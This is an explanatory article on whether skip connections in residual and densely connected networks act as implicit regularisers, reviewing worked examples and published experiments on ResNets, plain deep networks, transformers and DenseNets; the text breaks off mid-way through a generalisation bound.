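# Implicit regularisation in residual and densely connected networks, and why it is hard to analyse

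## What are skip connections, and what is implicit regularisation?

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers using adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and joins it to a later output. Residual networks (ResNets) join the two by addition. Densely connected networks (DenseNets) join them by concatenation, which means placing the lists end to end. A plain network has no skip connections, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

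Skip connections became standard in image recognition and then spread to other areas. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, describe the residual form as the backbone of modern large language models. Networks with skip connections often do well on new data even when their designers do little to stop them from fitting the training data too closely. Researchers still dispute whether the connections help networks do well on new data or only make deep networks trainable.

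### Plain layers, residual blocks and dense blocks

A plain layer computes σ(Wx), where x is the input vector, W is a matrix of weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. σ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If x = (1,2) and W has rows (1,1) and (1,−1), then Wx = (3,−1) and the layer outputs (3,0). The input (0,3) gives the same output, so every later layer also gives the same result for both inputs. In image networks the layer is usually a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and produces a stack of filtered images called channels.

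A residual block computes x + F(x), where F, the residual branch, is the trainable part. With the layer above as F, the block's output is (1,2) + (3,0) = (4,2). He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to fix what they called the degradation problem, in which adding layers to a plain network beyond a certain depth raised its training error. In principle, the extra layers could avoid this by copying their input forward. He and colleagues suspected that gradient-based training has trouble finding that solution in a stack of nonlinear layers, and that pushing F towards zero would be easier. If every weight in the example is set to zero, the plain layer outputs (0,0), while the residual block outputs its input, (1,2), unchanged.

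In their networks, F has two or three layers, for instance F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), with a further ReLU after the addition. The skip path has no weights except where the width of the network changes, so a plain and a residual network can have the same depth, width and number of weights, and can be compared directly.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, replaced the sum with concatenation. Within a dense block, layer l computes

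xₗ = Hₗ(concat(x₀, x₁, …, xₗ₋₁)),

where Hₗ is the layer's own transformation (in their case batch normalisation, which the next part explains, then a ReLU, then a convolution). With the same numbers as before, the first layer turns x₀ = (1,2) into x₁ = (3,0), and the second layer receives (1,2,3,0). Nothing has merged. After an addition the next layer receives only (4,2), which many other pairs of vectors also sum to, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this summing gets in the way of information passing through a ResNet.

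Concatenation makes the input to each successive layer wider. If a block starts with k₀ channels and every layer adds k, layer l has k₀ + k(l−1) input channels. Huang and colleagues call k the growth rate, and it can be small. With k₀ = 16 and k = 12, the twelfth layer has 148 input channels and adds 12. Because concatenation needs images of equal size, a DenseNet consists of several dense blocks with transition layers between them that shrink the images. Newer designs fall between residual and dense connections. For example, the hyper-connections that Li and colleagues extend keep several parallel copies of the residual sum, and the mixing between them is learned.

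### Training error, test error and the tools of training

Training error is the fraction of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the fraction it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) gives the extreme case of a predictor that memorises the training set, which can have zero training error and still do little better than guessing on anything else. A network with a larger gap can still be the better classifier. For example, a network with 0% training error and 7% test error has a gap of 7 points, but it classifies fresh examples better than one with errors of 5% and 8%, whose gap is only 3 points. Much of the argument over skip connections is about which of these quantities changes.

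Gradient descent is the basic training algorithm. It starts from some weights θ₀, usually random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers a training loss J, a smooth measure of misfit:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇J(θₜ).

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇J(θ). Theorists often work with gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent with a finite step cannot settle stably at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply (where the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix exceeds 2/η).

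Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, so each step also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps signals from vanishing or growing too large as they pass through many layers. He and colleagues used weight decay (λ = 0.0001) and batch normalisation in both their plain and residual networks, and they also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. So even the original ResNets had a little deliberate regularisation.

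### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation deliberately limits how closely a network fits its training data, for example through weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) or data augmentation such as crops and flips. Implicit regularisation is a tendency for training to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. It arises from the architecture or the training algorithm, without an added penalty.

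Evidence for implicit regularisation comes from experiments like Neyshabur's, which used small networks with one hidden layer and no explicit regularisation on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as the network grew beyond that, although classical theory predicts that it should rise as the network overfits. Neyshabur then tried to provoke overfitting by giving 5% of the training examples random labels, but larger networks still did no worse. Adding weight decay helped a little but did not change the pattern.

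Large networks have many weight settings with zero training error, most of which would do badly on new data. Something in the training procedure must therefore lead to the better ones. Neyshabur's experiments do not show what it is, and they involve no skip connections.

### Preferences due to the architecture and to the optimiser

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) say that the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. Their subject is image generators, but the distinction applies generally. Terminology often follows it too. For example, *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reserves "implicit bias" for the optimiser and "inductive bias" for the architecture.

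The optimiser's role is fairly easy to demonstrate. On data that a straight line (or a flat surface, in more dimensions) can separate into two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the largest Euclidean distance to the nearest example. With the same model and data, coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches a different boundary, which maximises a margin measured with a different norm.

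An architecture can also change which function gradient descent picks, even when the set of functions the network can compute stays the same. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. They compared two kinds of network without nonlinearities, one fully connected and one convolutional with filters as wide as the input. Both can compute exactly the linear functions of the input. If training drives the loss to zero and the weights settle into a fixed direction, the fully connected network approaches the largest-margin boundary at any depth, while the convolutional one tends towards classifiers that use few frequencies of the input signal, more strongly as depth increases.

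Skip connections belong mostly to this last case. A residual block with a flexible enough branch can compute much the same functions as a plain one, so if the connection acts as a regulariser, it probably does so by changing which solution gradient descent reaches.

### A 2×2 example

The effect appears even with one training example, the input x = (1,0) with target y = (2,0), and a model that multiplies its input by a 2×2 matrix W. The loss is J(W) = ½‖Wx − y‖². The product Wx is the first column of W, so the loss is zero whenever that column is (2,0). Every matrix with rows (2,a) and (0,b) therefore fits the example exactly, for any a and b.

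The gradient of the loss is the matrix

∇J(W) = (Wx − y)xᵀ.

The gradient's entry in row i and column j is the error in output i multiplied by input coordinate j. The second input coordinate is zero, so the second column of the gradient is zero at every step, and gradient descent never changes the second column of W. If W starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the first error is (−2, 0). The top-left entry of W moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, while the other entries stay at 0.

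A residual block with a one-layer linear branch computes x + Vx = (I + V)x, so its weight matrix is W = I + V, where I is the identity matrix. If V is trained from V = 0, the gradient with respect to V has the same form, so the second column of V also stays at zero. The second column of W therefore stays equal to the second column of I, which is (0,1).

| Step | W, starting from W = 0 | W = I + V, starting from V = 0 |
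|---|---|---|
| 0 | rows (0, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| 1 | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) |
| 2 | rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (1.75, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Limit | rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Output for the unseen input (0,1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both models fit the training example perfectly and can represent exactly the same matrices, but they give different outputs for an input outside the training set. The plain model discards the second coordinate, while the residual model copies it.

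Vardi explains that in linear regression, gradient flow ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the starting weights. Both answers follow from this rule. Among the matrices with rows (2,a) and (0,b), the one closest to the zero matrix has a = b = 0, and the one closest to the identity has a = 0 and b = 1. Weight decay would push in the same two directions. Shrinking W pulls the whole map towards zero, while shrinking V pulls it towards copying its input, so the skip connection also changes the effect of an explicit penalty.

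More data leaves fewer directions untrained, but some remain until the examples span the input space. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) derive a general formula showing that, with n independent examples in d dimensions, a linear layer changes only along the n directions the examples span and keeps its starting weights along the other d − n. They also trained networks to reproduce a single image of a handwritten 7. A one-layer network with random starting weights turned unrelated images into noise, as the formula predicts. Fully connected networks of about six layers tended to output the 7 whatever the input. Convolutional networks of up to five layers copied new images fairly accurately, but a 20-layer one produced the 7 again. All of these were plain networks that could have represented the copying function.

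Which answer is better in the 2×2 case depends on the task. If the true map doubles the first coordinate and ignores the second, perhaps because the second is only noise, the plain model is right. If the true map instead leaves the second coordinate unchanged, the residual model is right. In general, if the true matrix has second column (a,b), the squared error on the input (0,1) is a² + (b−1)² for the residual model and a² + b² for the plain model, so the residual model does better exactly when b is greater than ½. He and colleagues argued similarly that a residual block should make training easier when the best function is closer to the identity than to zero. The example here concerns accuracy on unseen inputs rather than ease of training.

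This preference depends on the initialisation and the optimiser as well as the architecture. Starting the plain model from W = I gives the residual answer without a skip connection. *DiracNets* (2017) used this idea in a working design, writing each convolution's weights as an identity part plus a learned part. An optimiser that added random noise to every weight at each step would change the second column too, and both preferences would gradually disappear.

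The example is also simpler than any useful residual network. He and colleagues saw no advantage from one-layer branches, and the argument already starts to fail with two layers. Let the branch be F(x) = BAx, with A and B both trainable and starting from small random values. The gradient for A again has a zero second column, so A's response to the input (0,1) never changes. But B acts on the output of A, and A's outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) are generally not orthogonal, so updating B to fit the one example also changes the block's output for (0,1). The size of that change depends on the random starting values and the whole course of training.

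## Do residual networks overfit less, or only train better?

A skip connection can lower test error by lowering training error or by narrowing the generalisation gap. Only a lower test error at the same training error would count as regularisation. Telling which of these happens requires the training and test errors of a plain and a residual network that are otherwise identical. The plain network also has to fit its training data about as well as the residual one, and for several years deep plain networks did not.

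### The degradation experiments

He and colleagues ran their main comparison on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained plain and residual networks of 18 and 34 layers. Where the width changed, they padded the skip path with zeros, so the plain and residual networks of each depth had the same number of weights. The table gives the share of validation images that each network misclassified.

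| Depth | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network had a higher test error than the 18-layer one, and its training error was higher throughout training, so the problem was underfitting. He et al. attribute the 34-layer residual network's 3.5-point lead over the plain one to its lower training error. At 18 layers, where the optimiser could still find a good solution for the plain network, the two test errors differ by only 0.06 points, though the residual network converged faster. If skip connections regularised strongly at every depth, the gap at 18 layers should be larger, but this comparison could miss an effect that grows with depth.

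"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compared plain networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Training error rose with depth, the 56-layer network had a higher test error than the 20-layer one, and a 110-layer plain network ended above 60% error. The residual versions improved with depth, with test errors of 8.75% at 20 layers, 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110 (the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%). Vanishing gradients did not seem to cause the plain networks' higher training error, since their gradients had healthy sizes. Tripling the training time on ImageNet did not fix the problem.

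Residual networks also degrade with depth, but more slowly than plain networks. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss of simplified plain networks from 0.13 to 0.46 (a factor of 3.54) and that of simplified residual networks from 0.055 to 0.083 (a factor of 1.51). In *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020), ResNets of the original design had a higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and at 2,000 layers they did not start to converge.

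The skip path also has to pass its input on almost unchanged. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) altered the skip path of the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. Removing it gave a test error above 20%, which they recorded as a failure. Halving both the skip path and the residual branch gave 12.35%. Putting a small learned convolution on the skip path gave 12.22%, even though that convolution could have learned to copy its input. Training error was also higher in the altered networks, which suggests the problem was optimisation rather than a lack of capacity.

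### Residual networks that overfit

Skip connections do not prevent overfitting. He and colleagues also trained a 1,202-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its training error was below 0.1%, about the same as the 110-layer network's, but its test error was higher, at 7.93% against 6.43%. It had 19.4 million weights against 1.7 million, and they concluded that it was too large for such a small dataset. The same happened in the 2016 experiments on ImageNet, where a 200-layer ResNet of the original design had a lower training error than a 152-layer one but a higher validation error (21.8% against 21.3%).

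The 2016 paper also contains a result that looks much more like regularisation. In the original block, a ReLU follows the addition, so the signal on the skip path passes through a nonlinearity. The paper's "pre-activation" block instead puts batch normalisation and the ReLU before each weight layer, inside the residual branch, so the skip path carries the signal unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this cut the median test error from 6.61% to 6.37% at 110 layers and from 5.93% to 5.46% at 164 layers, even though the final training loss was slightly higher.

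He and colleagues presumed that batch normalisation caused the difference in generalisation, but did not test this separately. In the original block, the normalised output of the branch is added to an unnormalised skip signal, so the next weight layer receives an unnormalised input, whereas in the pre-activation block every weight layer receives a normalised one. The result shows that two residual networks with the same parts in a different order can generalise differently. It cannot show that skip connections themselves regularise, because both designs have them.

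The results at 1,001 layers are harder to interpret. Pre-activation cut the test error from 7.61% to 4.92%, but it also made training much faster and gave the lowest training loss of any model tested, so better optimisation accounts for at least part of the gain. The 1,001-layer pre-activation network, with 10.2 million weights, also had a lower test error than the 110- and 164-layer versions. Extreme depth therefore does not always cause overfitting on CIFAR-10, and the original residual block may partly explain the 1,202-layer result.

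### Making deep plain networks trainable

A sharper test needs deep plain networks that train properly, and that requires knowing why they usually fail. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, describe the problem through the cosine similarity c between a network's representations of two inputs. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a very wide ReLU network with random weights, each layer changes c to

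C(c) = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c)·c] / π.

Two perpendicular inputs start with c = 0. After one layer c is about 0.32, after two 0.49, after three 0.60, and after fifty 0.99. The untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so gradient descent has little information for telling them apart.

A skip connection slows this down. If a block outputs w·x + √(1−w²)·R(x), where R is a ReLU layer followed by a linear one, then c becomes w²c + (1−w²)C(c). With w = 0.9, the first block moves c only from 0 to 0.06. The methods below try to get a similar benefit without skip connections.

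Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained plain convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers without batch normalisation by choosing the starting weights. They initialised the networks with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector, and with every weight in each convolution filter set to zero except those at its centre. They also used the tanh activation, which is almost linear near zero. The networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

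Their most useful result for the dispute came from a variant of the recipe that spread the orthogonal starting weights over the whole filter. CIFAR-10 networks with 32 or more layers still reached 100% training accuracy (they stopped the deepest one, at 8,192 layers, early). But test accuracy fell steadily with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network was barely more accurate than a fully connected one. Weights spread over the filter make each layer average neighbouring positions, so most spatial detail is lost after thousands of layers. Concentrating the weights at the filter's centre removed the decline. These networks had the same architecture and could all fit the data, so the difference in generalisation came from the starting weights.

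Xiao and colleagues' 82% is far below the roughly 93% of the 110-layer ResNet, but they deliberately left out common techniques such as learning-rate decay, and they shrank the images early to save computation. A 50-layer version without the early shrinking reached 89.9%, about as good as the best tanh network they could find. Test accuracy stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers, which they took as a sign that residual connections and batch normalisation probably do more than make training efficient. This evidence is indirect because they did not train a matching ResNet, which might have stopped improving too.

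The result undercuts the common claim that very deep plain networks can't be trained. Oyedotun, Al Ismaeil and Aouada (2020), in *Why is Everyone Training Very Deep Neural Network with Skip Connections?*, described plain networks as "absolutely untrainable beyond some depth" and argued that skip connections improve both optimisation and generalisation. Their description of plain networks is fair with standard starting weights but false with the right ones.

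### Equal training speed, lower test accuracy

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) compared plain networks with standard ResNets in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, replaces each activation function φ(x) with γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and fixes the four constants before training so that the similarity map of the whole network stays close to the identity, c → c. They removed the skip connections and batch normalisation from a 101-layer ResNet, applied Deep Kernel Shaping, and trained the network on ImageNet.

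How well the plain networks trained depended on the optimiser. With K-FAC, which rescales each step using an estimate of how the loss curves, they trained as fast as a standard ResNet, except when they used ReLU. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they trained more slowly and underfitted. Even when plain networks trained with K-FAC fit the training data about as well as the ResNet, their test accuracy was lower, which Martens and colleagues called increased overfitting.

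But the standard ResNet also had batch normalisation, which the plain network lacked. Martens and colleagues therefore added skip connections to the plain network without adding batch normalisation. With K-FAC, training speed stayed the same, and test accuracy hardly improved except with ReLU, where they attributed the gain to better fitting. On this evidence, the lack of batch normalisation, or of something else in the standard design, explains the gap better than the lack of skip connections. They used no weight decay, because the penalty acts differently on networks with and without batch normalisation, and they tuned the learning rate for training loss. These choices limit how far the result generalises, and they left the standard ResNets a few points below their usual test accuracy.

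Zhang and colleagues reached a different answer with a related method. They replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number α, and chose α based on the network's depth. A leaky ReLU equals αx + (1−α)ReLU(x), so it contains a weighted copy of its input. They proved that, before training, a plain network built from it has the same similarity map as a ResNet with weighted skip connections, although every signal in the plain network still passes through every weight matrix.

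They compared three networks on ImageNet: a standard ResNet with batch normalisation, the plain network, and a residual network without batch normalisation whose skip path has weight 0.8. The figures are validation accuracies in per cent. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Layers | Optimiser | Epochs | Standard ResNet | Plain | Residual, no batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 90 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
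| 50 | K-FAC | 180 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| 50 | SGD | 90 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| 50 | SGD | 180 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 90 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 180 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| 101 | SGD | 90 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| 101 | SGD | 180 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 77.4 |

Changing the optimiser changes the plain networks' results by two to four points and the standard ResNets' results by almost nothing. Doubling the training time also helps the plain networks much more than the standard ResNets. Both patterns suggest that optimisation still explains part of the gap. The last column is harder to reconcile with the 2021 findings. Without batch normalisation, the residual networks match or beat the standard ResNets under K-FAC, and after 180 epochs they lead the plain networks by 1.0 point at 50 layers and 2.5 points at 101, so the skip connections appear to matter here and batch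 normalisation does not.

The training recipes may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also tried Deep Kernel Shaping, and found that skip connections added 2.9 points to the accuracy of a 101-layer network (73.9% to 76.8%, with K-FAC and a smooth activation). Unlike the 2021 team, they searched for the best weight decay and dropout rate and smoothed the training labels. Without dropout, the accuracy of their 101-layer residual network with no batch normalisation falls from 77.8% to 77.0% after 90 epochs, while the plain network stays at 74.2%. So 0.8 points of the residual network's 3.6-point lead came from responding better to an explicit regulariser, and the rest remains unexplained.

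### The gap at equal training error

None of the experiments covered here matches the training errors of a plain and a residual network exactly and then tabulates their test errors. Martens and colleagues come closest, but they give their results as curves. The main tables of Zhang and colleagues give only validation accuracy, so the remaining gap has to be estimated from their best-trained plain networks.

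Nearly all of the original gap disappeared once the plain networks could train. With an ordinary ReLU, SGD and 90 epochs, their plain networks reached 63.7% accuracy at 50 layers and 41.6% at 101, which is 12.6 and 36.3 points behind the ResNets. With the leaky ReLU, K-FAC and 180 epochs, the plain networks trailed by 0.6 and 1.7 points. If they were still fitting the training data slightly less well than the ResNets, the gap at equal training error would be even smaller.

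Several confounders survive:

- **Training length.** In a further test with SGD and layers of twice the width, the gap was 0.6 points at 50 layers and 1.0 at 101. The plain networks had 360 epochs and the ResNets 90, because the ResNets overfitted when they trained for 360. Equal epochs would have favoured the plain networks, and unequal epochs leave the two at different stages of training.
- **Batch normalisation.** It has a regularising effect of its own, and dropout stood in for it in the plain networks. Adding it to the plain networks is no remedy. With an ordinary ReLU and K-FAC it changed accuracy from 72.6% to 72.8% at 50 layers and from 71.8% to 67.6% at 101.
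- **Capacity.** Equal width does not mean an equal set of functions. For ReLU, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so a plain layer can copy its input if it has neurons to spare for the job. According to *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026), a feed-forward block acting on d-dimensional vectors generally needs d extra neurons to reproduce its own skip connection, and d − 1 are not enough.

One comparison avoids most of these problems because both of its networks are plain. Zhang and colleagues used K-FAC to train both their leaky-ReLU networks and ordinary ReLU networks. The ReLU networks fitted the training data as well or better, but their validation accuracy was about two points lower (72.6% against 74.6% for 50 layers, and 71.8% against 74.2% for 101). The networks that resemble a ResNet at initialisation therefore generalised better without fitting the training data better. Xiao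 and colleagues' filters support the same conclusion. If a skip connection does regularise, part of its effect may come from the function the network computes before training, which a plain network can partly imitate.

### Transformers without skip connections

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates self-attention layers, which mix information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each layer normally has its own skip connection. Removing them all hinders training, as it does in image networks. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), a standard transformer without skip connections stalled at a training loss of around 7.5 and became trainable only after changes to self-attention. Even then, it needed about five times as many training steps to match a residual model, according to *The Quantization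 Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026).

Most of the damage from removing skip connections in transformers seems to come from self-attention. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* cites experiments on vision transformers in which self-attention failed to train without its skip connection, while the feed-forward layers got only gradually worse. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) compares transformers with and without skip connections at 2, 6 and 10 layers, and those with skip connections always reached a lower training error. The comparison used the first layers of a pretrained model, which presumably had skip connections, so it may favour the transformers that kept them.

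These results mostly show whether the networks train, and give little evidence about overfitting. Martens and colleagues expected overfitting to matter less as the field moved to very large datasets, like those used to train language models. If so, a difference in quality between two language models is more likely to reflect how well each one fitted its training data.

The most recent work has narrowed the quality gap between transformers with and without skip connections. Ji and others had earlier found an initialisation that let transformers without skip connections train as efficiently as residual ones, but it worked poorly beyond 12 layers. Ji and colleagues reached 24 layers by combining orthogonal starting weights with an optimiser that, like K-FAC, uses more than the raw gradient, and by rescaling the attention scores by depth. Their model performed comparably to a residual model on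 eight language tasks, with a small drop at full numerical precision.

When they rounded the activations to a few bits, as engineers do to save memory and communication, the residual model's accuracy fell sharply, below that of the plain model, which held up much better. Their explanation is that a plain layer averages many coordinates together, which smooths out extreme values, whereas a skip connection carries each extreme value forward unchanged.

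## Do dense connections reduce overfitting further?

Huang and colleagues made a stronger claim for concatenation than He and colleagues had made for addition. In their 2016 paper, they wrote that DenseNet's short connections have "a regularizing effect" and tend to prevent overfitting when the training set is small or unaugmented. The journal version, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), describes the effect as "strong". The comparisons are mostly with ResNets, so they help show whether dense connections regularise more than residual ones, but give less evidence on whether either kind regularises more than having no skip connections.

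### The CIFAR results

The main evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 500 images in each. Huang and colleagues trained networks with and without augmentation. The table gives test errors in per cent from the 2016 paper. The growth rate, k, is the number of channels each layer adds.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | CIFAR-10, augmented | CIFAR-100, no augmentation | CIFAR-100, augmented |
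|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 1.7M | 13.63 | 6.41 | 44.74 | 27.22 |
| Pre-activation ResNet, 164 layers | 1.7M | 11.26 | 5.46 | 35.58 | 24.33 |
| Pre-activation ResNet, 1,001 layers | 10.2M | 10.56 | 4.62 | 33.47 | 22.71 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers, k = 12 | 1.0M | 7.00 | 5.24 | 27.55 | 24.42 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, k = 12 | 7.0M | 5.77 | 4.10 | 23.79 | 20.20 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, k = 24 | 27.2M | 5.83 | 3.74 | 23.42 | 19.25 |

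With data augmentation, the 40-layer DenseNet and the 164-layer ResNet have nearly the same error. Without it, the DenseNet's error is 4.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 points lower on CIFAR-100. A regulariser should produce this pattern, because it helps most when data are scarce.

However, every unaugmented DenseNet result in the table also used dropout, at a rate of 0.2, and the paper mentions no dropout for the ResNets. When Huang and colleagues trained the 40-layer DenseNet once without dropout, its error rose to 8.85% on CIFAR-10 and 32.53% on CIFAR-100, which reduced its lead over the 164-layer ResNet to 2.4 and 3.1 points. Dropout, an explicit regulariser, therefore accounted for over 40% of the original lead on CIFAR-10 and about 60% on CIFAR-100.

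The remaining lead is probably larger than the noise between runs, and the DenseNet without dropout also beats the 1,001-layer ResNet, which has ten times as many weights. Huang and colleagues suggested that DenseNets overfit less because they use their weights more efficiently. But having few weights cannot be the whole reason, since adding weights lowered the error without data augmentation for the ResNets (from 11.26% to 10.56%) and, at first, for the DenseNets (from 7.00% to 5.77%).

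The paper tabulates no training errors for these runs. Networks of this size can usually fit unaugmented CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and if all of them did so here, the remaining lead is regularisation in the strict sense. The closest thing to a direct check is a pair of training curves on augmented CIFAR-10. The 1,001-layer ResNet reached a lower training loss than the 100-layer DenseNet with 7.0 million weights but had a higher test error (4.62% against 4.10%), so the DenseNet's advantage there did not come from fitting the training data better. The journal version repeated the comparison with a DenseNet of 0.8 million weights, which also had a higher training loss than the ResNet and had about the same test error (4.51%).

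Huang and colleagues suspected overfitting in two places. On unaugmented CIFAR-10, raising k from 12 to 24 roughly quadrupled the number of weights and raised the error from 5.77% to 5.83%. They said this increase was within normal fluctuation, but they evaluated each setting only once, so they could not confirm this. In the journal version, a 250-layer DenseNet with 15.3 million weights did barely better than a 100-layer one with 0.8 million on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (1.74% error against 1.76%). They suggested that very deep models tend to overfit on such an easy task.

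### Why each layer can be so narrow

A plain layer has to pass on everything that later layers will need, whereas a DenseNet layer only has to add new features because later layers in its block also receive the earlier ones directly.

Dense connections greatly reduce the number of weights. A convolution with 3×3 filters needs 9 weights for each pair of input and output channels. In the block described earlier, with 16 starting channels and k = 12, the twelfth layer takes in 148 channels and outputs 12, so it needs 9 × 148 × 12 = 15,984 weights. A plain layer with 148 input and 148 output channels needs 197,136. All twelve layers of the dense block together need 106,272, about half as many as that one plain layer.

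The journal version reduces the number of weights further. A bottleneck, which is a 1×1 convolution, first reduces each layer's input to 4k channels, and the transition layers between blocks halve the number of channels. With both changes, a 100-layer DenseNet with k = 12 has 0.8 million weights instead of 7.0 million. Its CIFAR-10 error rises only from 5.77% to 5.92% without data augmentation, but from 4.10% to 4.51% with it.

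Huang and colleagues call this feature reuse, and checked whether trained networks do it. For each layer of a 40-layer DenseNet, they averaged the absolute size of the weights attached to each earlier layer's output. Every layer spread its weights over many earlier layers in its block, so late layers use early features. Layers in the second and third blocks put the least weight on the output of the preceding transition layer, which suggests that much of that output is redundant. Weight size is a rough guide because each layer's batch normalisation also applies a learned scale to every input channel, so a small weight combined with a large scale can matter as much as a large weight.

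### What happens when some connections go

A better test is to remove connections and retrain. Huang and colleagues did this on ImageNet with networks of many depths, letting each layer read only the most recent 4, 8 or 12 layers. Validation error rose, and beyond some depth, adding layers stopped reducing it. Training error followed a similar trend. If the long connections mainly prevented overfitting, removing them should have raised test error without raising training error. The long connections therefore seem to help the network fit the training data on ImageNet.

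Their other variants suggest that not every connection is needed. One connected odd layers only to even layers and even layers only to odd ones, which halved the number of connections. It was slightly less accurate for the same number of weights but more accurate for the same amount of computation, except at large depth. Another extended dense connections across the whole network, with no learned transition layers between blocks, and was clearly less accurate by both measures. Huang and colleagues thought that transition layers help by compressing redundant features.

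DenseNets also do better on ImageNet than ResNets with similar numbers of weights or amounts of computation, but the advantage is one of efficiency. A 201-layer DenseNet with 20 million weights had about the same validation error as a 101-layer ResNet with more than 40 million. A DenseNet needing as much computation as a 50-layer ResNet performed as well as a 101-layer ResNet, which needs twice as much. The experiments used training settings that others had tuned for ResNets, which if anything should have put the DenseNets at a disadvantage.

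Concatenation may not be necessary for these gains. *ResNet or DenseNet?* (2020) kept the convolutional blocks of a ResNet and replaced its skip connections with dense shortcuts that normalise and weight earlier outputs before adding them. The resulting network outperformed the ResNet by a significant margin with almost no extra parameters, and it needed less computation than a DenseNet to perform about as well.

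Zhu et al. (2018), in *Sparsely Connected Convolutional Networks*, warned that overly dense skip connections bring a "potential risk of overfitting", redundant weights and heavy memory use. This is the opposite of Huang and colleagues' claim that dense connections reduce overfitting, but it is only a warning about a risk, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference in overfitting would be.

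### A classifier that can read early features

Another explanation for the CIFAR results is that a DenseNet's final classifier can use simpler features. In a plain network, the classifier receives only the last layer's output, which has passed through every nonlinearity, while in a DenseNet it also receives features that have passed through fewer. A Chinese engineering blog post, *Backbone 网络-DenseNet 论文解读* (嵌入式视觉, 2023), attributes to the DenseNet authors the intuition that using these features makes it easier to reach a smooth decision function that generalises well. The post adds that a theorem proves the advantage.

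The theorem comes from Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2016), in *AdaNet*. It covers two-class networks whose output unit can read every hidden layer. The output is f = Σₖ wₖ·hₖ, where hₖ holds the features of layer k and wₖ the weights that the output unit gives them, with all the absolute weights summing to 1. With high probability over the draw of m training examples, the test error R(f) satisfies

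R(f) ≤ R̂_ρ(f) + (4/ρ) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖₁ ℜₘ(Hₖ) + smaller terms.

R̂_ρ(f) is the fraction of training examples that f classifies wrongly or with a margin of at most ρ. The Rademacher complexity ℜₘ(Hₖ) measures how well the functions available at layer k can fit random labels, and ‖wₖ‖₁ is the total absolute weight on that layer. The sum is therefore an average of the layers' complexities, weighted by how much the classifier uses each.

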